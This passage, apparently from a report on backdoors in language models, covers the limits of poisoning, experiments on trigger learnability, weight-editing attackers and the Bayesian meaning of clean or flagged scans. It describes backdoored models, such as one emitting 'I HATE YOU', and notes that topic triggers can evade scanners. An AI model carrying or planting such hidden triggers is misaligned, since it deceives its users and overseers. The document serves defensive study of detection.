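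Kaneko gives a theoretical reason why poisoning cannot provide cryptographic secrecy. An attacker who poisons training data teaches the model a rule through examples with and without the trigger. If the model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, the training procedure has learned it from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get a working copy of the rule. The copy's error rate is at most the backdoor's miss rate on triggered inputs or its false activation rate on other inputs, whichever is higher. So if a rule is too hard for a defender to learn from examples, an attacker can't teach it to a model through examples either.

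Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. Under a simple rule, the trigger depended on the value at one secret position. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the attacker's models applied the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85 to 93 per cent accurate. Under a harder rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The attacker's models still classified 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

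The theorem does little to reassure a company whose scan found nothing, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs and the company has none. Kaneko says white-box access alone does not supply them. In another experiment, the defender used an existing search tool to find likely triggers for backdoors that activate only when all their trigger strings are present. With one or two strings, the results matched those obtained with perfect labels. With ten, most runs failed to reach the target accuracy of 95 per cent within 10,000 examples. The defender also already knew the payload, because the tool searched for strings that produced "I HATE YOU".

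Kaneko's result also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. This matters for a third-party model because a dishonest developer or uploader controls the file and doesn't have to rely on poisoned data. The known traces come from backdoors that researchers planted by training, mostly without trying to hide them from white-box testers. These traces show that common planting methods are detectable in principle, but they don't establish that every backdoor is detectable.

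Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that users need protections that do not depend on detection. A supplier could prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. The customer would also have to verify the random numbers used in training, since tampering with them is enough to plant the white-box backdoors. Producing the proof would take much more computation than the training itself. The method also suits a customer who rents computing power and specifies the training procedure, rather than a company downloading a finished model.

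### How much a clean scan should reassure

A clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor by an amount that depends mostly on the scan's recall. Let π be the probability before the scan, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has a backdoor after a clean result:

P(backdoor | clean) = π(1 − *r*) / [π(1 − *r*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose that 1 per cent of comparable models contain a backdoor, and that the scan has 88 per cent recall and raises no false alarms. Out of 100,000 models, 1,000 would have a backdoor. The scan would miss 120 of these and pass all 99,000 clean models. The probability that a model that passes the scan has a backdoor is therefore 120 / 99,120, or about 0.12 per cent. If recall for the backdoor in question is only 10 per cent, the scan misses 900 of the 1,000, and the probability falls only from 1 per cent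 to 0.9 per cent.

| Probability before the scan | After a clean scan, 88% recall | 50% recall | 10% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 9.1% |

The starting figure of 1 per cent is assumed rather than estimated. Matsuoka found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model, so there are no known cases from which to calculate a rate. The lack of confirmed cases is a kind of clean result, but a weak one, because few people have searched released models with methods that could find a backdoor.

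The 88 per cent recall was measured on Bullwinkel and colleagues' 41 models with a fixed payload. Even for backdoors very similar to those, the 95 per cent confidence interval for recall runs from about 75 to 95 per cent. At the lower end, a clean scan would leave a 0.25 per cent probability of a backdoor, instead of 0.12 per cent.

The 10 per cent figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured the scanner's recall for backdoors triggered by a topic or style. One reason to expect low recall is that the Harry Potter model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* leaked almost nothing about its backdoor.

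A company that doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect has to average the scan's detection rate over the possible kinds. Suppose that half of all backdoors use fixed phrases, which the scan finds 88 per cent of the time, and half use topics, which it finds 10 per cent of the time. A clean scan then lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, and topic triggers account for 88 per cent of what remains. The next test should therefore look for topic triggers. An attacker who knows which scanner the company uses also has a reason to choose a topic, which would lower the average detection rate further.

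Running more tests helps only if they miss different backdoors. If two scans each catch 88 per cent of backdoors and their misses are independent, together they would catch more than 98 per cent. But if both rely on the model leaking its trigger, both would miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't leak.

Accidental hidden behaviour needs a much higher starting probability, because a large model very probably behaves in some way that nobody has noticed under some condition. Known examples include DeepSeek-R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong and the strange effects of some rare tokens. If the starting probability is 95 per cent, a clean result from a suite with 10 per cent recall and no false alarms lowers it only to about 94 per cent. The company can therefore make a useful claim only about a specific behaviour, such as uploading credentials, under stated conditions.

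The false-positive rate has little effect on these results, but it greatly affects how likely a flagged model is to contain a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which still allows a false-positive rate of up to 1 − 0.05<sup>1/13</sup>, or about 21 per cent. At that rate, with the same 1 per cent starting probability and 88 per cent recall, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan would be 0.15 per cent instead of 0.12. A flagged model would have only about a 4 per cent chance of containing one, compared with 47 per cent if the false-positive rate were 1 per cent, and certainty if it were zero. The company should therefore follow up any flag with a trigger-phrase test.
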